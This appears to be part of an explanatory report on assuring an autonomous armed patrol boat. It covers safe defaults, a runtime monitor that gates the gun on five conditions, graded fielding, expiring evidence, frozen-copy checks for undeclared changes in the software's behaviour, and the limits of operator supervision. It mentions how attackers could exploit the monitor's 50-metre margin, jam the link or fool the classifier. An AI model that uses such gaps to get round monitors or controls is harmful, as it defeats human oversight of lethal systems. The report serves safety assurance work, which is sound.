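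A safe default determines what the boat does when no input arrives. Locking the gun when the link drops prevents an engagement that nobody can stop, but it lets an attacker disarm the boat with a jammer. If the boat keeps defending itself, it may fire on a fishing crew and the operator will be unable to intervene. Even stopping the boat can be dangerous in traffic, as the navy's drone-boat trials showed. The navy therefore has to choose a default for each place and mission, and test what people do when it takes effect.

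### A monitor between the software and the gun

In runtime assurance, a simpler, separately checked monitor blocks or overrides unsafe actions during operation. On the patrol boat, it could sit between the main software and the gun. For the mode in which the operator selects the target, it might allow firing only while all five of these conditions hold:

1. The operator authorised fire on this contact within the last 10 seconds.
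2. No "cease fire" has arrived since then.
3. A signal that she is still holding down the fire key has arrived within the last 0.5 seconds.
4. The craft is no farther from its position at the time of authorisation than a 40-knot boat could have travelled.
5. No other craft is within 50 metres of the line of fire.

If any condition fails, the monitor locks the gun, even in the middle of a burst, and the console shows which condition failed.

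Suppose the operator authorises fire on a dinghy, contact 12. The main software then stops tracking the dinghy and gives its number to a ferry 350 metres away. Four seconds after the authorisation, the software requests fire on contact 12. A 40-knot boat can cover only about 82 metres in that time, so condition 4 fails and the gun stays locked. Condition 3 covers a failed link. If signals take 0.4 seconds to arrive, the gun locks within 0.9 seconds of the operator releasing the key, even if "cease fire" never gets through.

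Five true-or-false conditions have 32 combinations, and the gun may fire in only one of them. Testers can try all 32, then concentrate on values near the limits of 10 seconds, 0.5 seconds and 50 metres. This strengthens step 4 of the assurance case, because an unusual sequence of commands can make the gun fire only if all five conditions hold.

Defining the boundary between safe and unsafe is much harder. The monitor can enforce only what it can measure. With a 50-metre margin, an attacker can shelter beside a ferry, but a smaller margin puts the ferry at greater risk. If an operator selects a fishing boat by mistake, all five conditions are still met. In the supervised mode, where the boat chooses its own target, the monitor would have to determine whether a craft is attacking, which is the same task that made the main software hard to test.

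Typed orders raise a similar difficulty. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that examine an AI agent's proposed action at the point where its output becomes a command. They warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a property that engineers can prove. For example, a checker could enforce "never fire without authorisation", but "keep an eye on the trawlers" is too vague to enforce.

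Testers also have to check the monitor, which rarely has to act. If the main software requests a wrong shot once in 10,000 encounters, 30,000 simulated encounters will produce only about three requests for the monitor to block. Testers can instead replace the main software with a program that sends only bad requests. If the monitor blocks 30,000 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it would let through fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind.

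If the main software and the monitor failed independently at these rates, there would be one wrong shot in 100 million encounters. But they may share a radar. If 1 bad request in 100 comes from a radar fault that also misleads the monitor, the rate of wrong shots rises to about 1 in a million encounters. A separate sensor would reduce this problem, but it costs money, and disagreements between the sensors would sometimes block a justified shot. If the monitor blocked even 2% of justified shots, the system would fail to defend the harbour in 1 attack out of 50.

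### Fielding the least risky functions first

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For these, Porter, Bieber and colleagues propose "Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding" in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They compare this approach to the training of medical residents. Developers train the system in all its skills, but the military first certifies and fields only the least risky skill, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the riskier skills. If the records show that it would have used them safely and competently, the military allows more functions and reduces supervision.

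The navy could first field the patrol boats with their guns locked, then allow them to warn, then to fire at craft the operator selects, and finally to defend themselves under supervision. While the guns were locked, the software would record each time it would have fired. If officers reviewed a month's records from all twenty boats and found that the software would never have fired at a harmless craft, the navy would have good evidence that such shots are rare in ordinary traffic.

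The weakness is that a recorded decision never changes what happens next. If the boat would have fired a warning burst at a trawler, nobody learns whether the crew would have turned away or panicked and steered towards the boat. The operator knows the gun is locked, so she gets no real practice at stopping it. If no attacks happen that month, the records may show many false alarms but can't show whether the system would miss an attacker. An enemy who has found a way to fool the system also has good reason not to use it until the gun is live.

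The proposal also depends on access to the data. Porter and colleagues want systems to have built-in recording and testers to have rights to the decision software and the data it produces. They report that companies' proprietary concerns had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers. The navy would therefore need to secure these rights in the contract, before it knows which records it will want.

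### Evidence with an expiry date

MIL-STD-882E requires a new acceptance decision when experience in service reveals a new hazard or shows that a known one is riskier than expected. Richard and colleagues go further, arguing that the decision to field agentic AI should be "a continuing act" because the system can change in service without a declared update. They call for expiry conditions on the evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

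They also recommend replacing one broad claim about the whole system with several narrow ones. These would cover the missions it may perform, the steps it takes as well as its final result, the rules it must obey during operation, and how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. For the patrol boat, the navy might claim only that, in one software version with the text box switched off, no burst starts or continues after "cease fire" has arrived. That claim doesn't cover mistaken commands, which need their own claim and a stated error rate.

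The boat's evidence could expire like this:

| Evidence | Expires when | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| "Cease fire" timing tests | Engineers change the gun software or the monitor | Program manager |
| Trials with operators | The training course changes, or a year passes | Training command |
| Classifier tests | The boat moves to another harbour | Test agency |
| Red-team results | An enemy captures a boat, or three months pass | Fleet commander |

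Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can develop ways to exploit a system and how quickly the system's own side can respond. The navy could use that measurement to decide how long red-team results remain valid. If enemy crews need about three months to develop a new trick, a red-team test that the system passed last year gives little reassurance.

Richard and colleagues describe detecting undeclared changes by keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and replaying a sample of live inputs through it. Suppose two identical copies of the boat's software normally disagree by chance in 20 of 1,000 encounters. If the fielded version disagrees with the frozen copy in 45, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The boat may have learned something harmful or something useful, such as the local ferry timetable, so someone still has to examine the differences. The frozen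 copy can also reveal slow changes, which a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may adapt to and miss.

A large enough difference could trigger a new approval, and Richard and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power as examples. They also mention approving plans for a limited range of changes in advance, as regulators do for medical devices. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled how much change should trigger retesting or withdrawal, and that researchers have not validated many of these methods in military command and control.

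An expiry date also has no effect if nobody enforces it. A commander who is short of boats will want to extend it, and GAO's audit found officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects. The navy could set the boat to return to warn-only mode when its evidence expires. This should happen in harbour, because a boat that disarmed itself during an attack would create a new hazard.

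### Relying on the supervisor

Richard and colleagues argue that keeping a person nominally in charge doesn't make her supervision effective. Programmes nonetheless often rely on the operator to catch whatever testing missed.

Operators pay less attention to a system that usually works, and even an attentive operator needs time to act. In the research that Richard and colleagues summarise, the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether an operator takes over successfully and often matters more than the operator's experience. Performance also falls when one person supervises several vehicles. Better explanations from the machine help in some tasks, but they can increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound plausible.

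Suppose the patrol boat's operators take 9.1 seconds on average to answer an alert, with the long tail of slow answers described earlier. If the boat waits ten seconds before it fires, about 67% of them will answer in time. If it waits five seconds, only about 17% will. These figures are optimistic, since an operator may answer quickly and still approve the wrong target. She may also see no sign of trouble, because software that has mistaken a trawler for an attacker sends the same alert that a real attacker would trigger. Her trainers probably also missed any situation that the testers didn't think of.

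A high approval rate can't show whether supervision works, because approvals rise both when the software improves and when operators stop checking. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. The navy could add drills in which the gun is secretly locked and the boat recommends a wrong target.

Richard and colleagues did not assess how to prove that supervision works, and they call this the largest remaining gap. Testers would need methods from human-factors research to close it. For the patrol boat, drills could provide part of the evidence. If operators stop seven out of ten wrong engagements in drills, the assurance case can rely on roughly that rate for similar errors. It should not rely on operators to catch errors that nobody thought to include, so the officer who approves the boat has to decide whether the monitor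 and the limits on use are enough protection against those.
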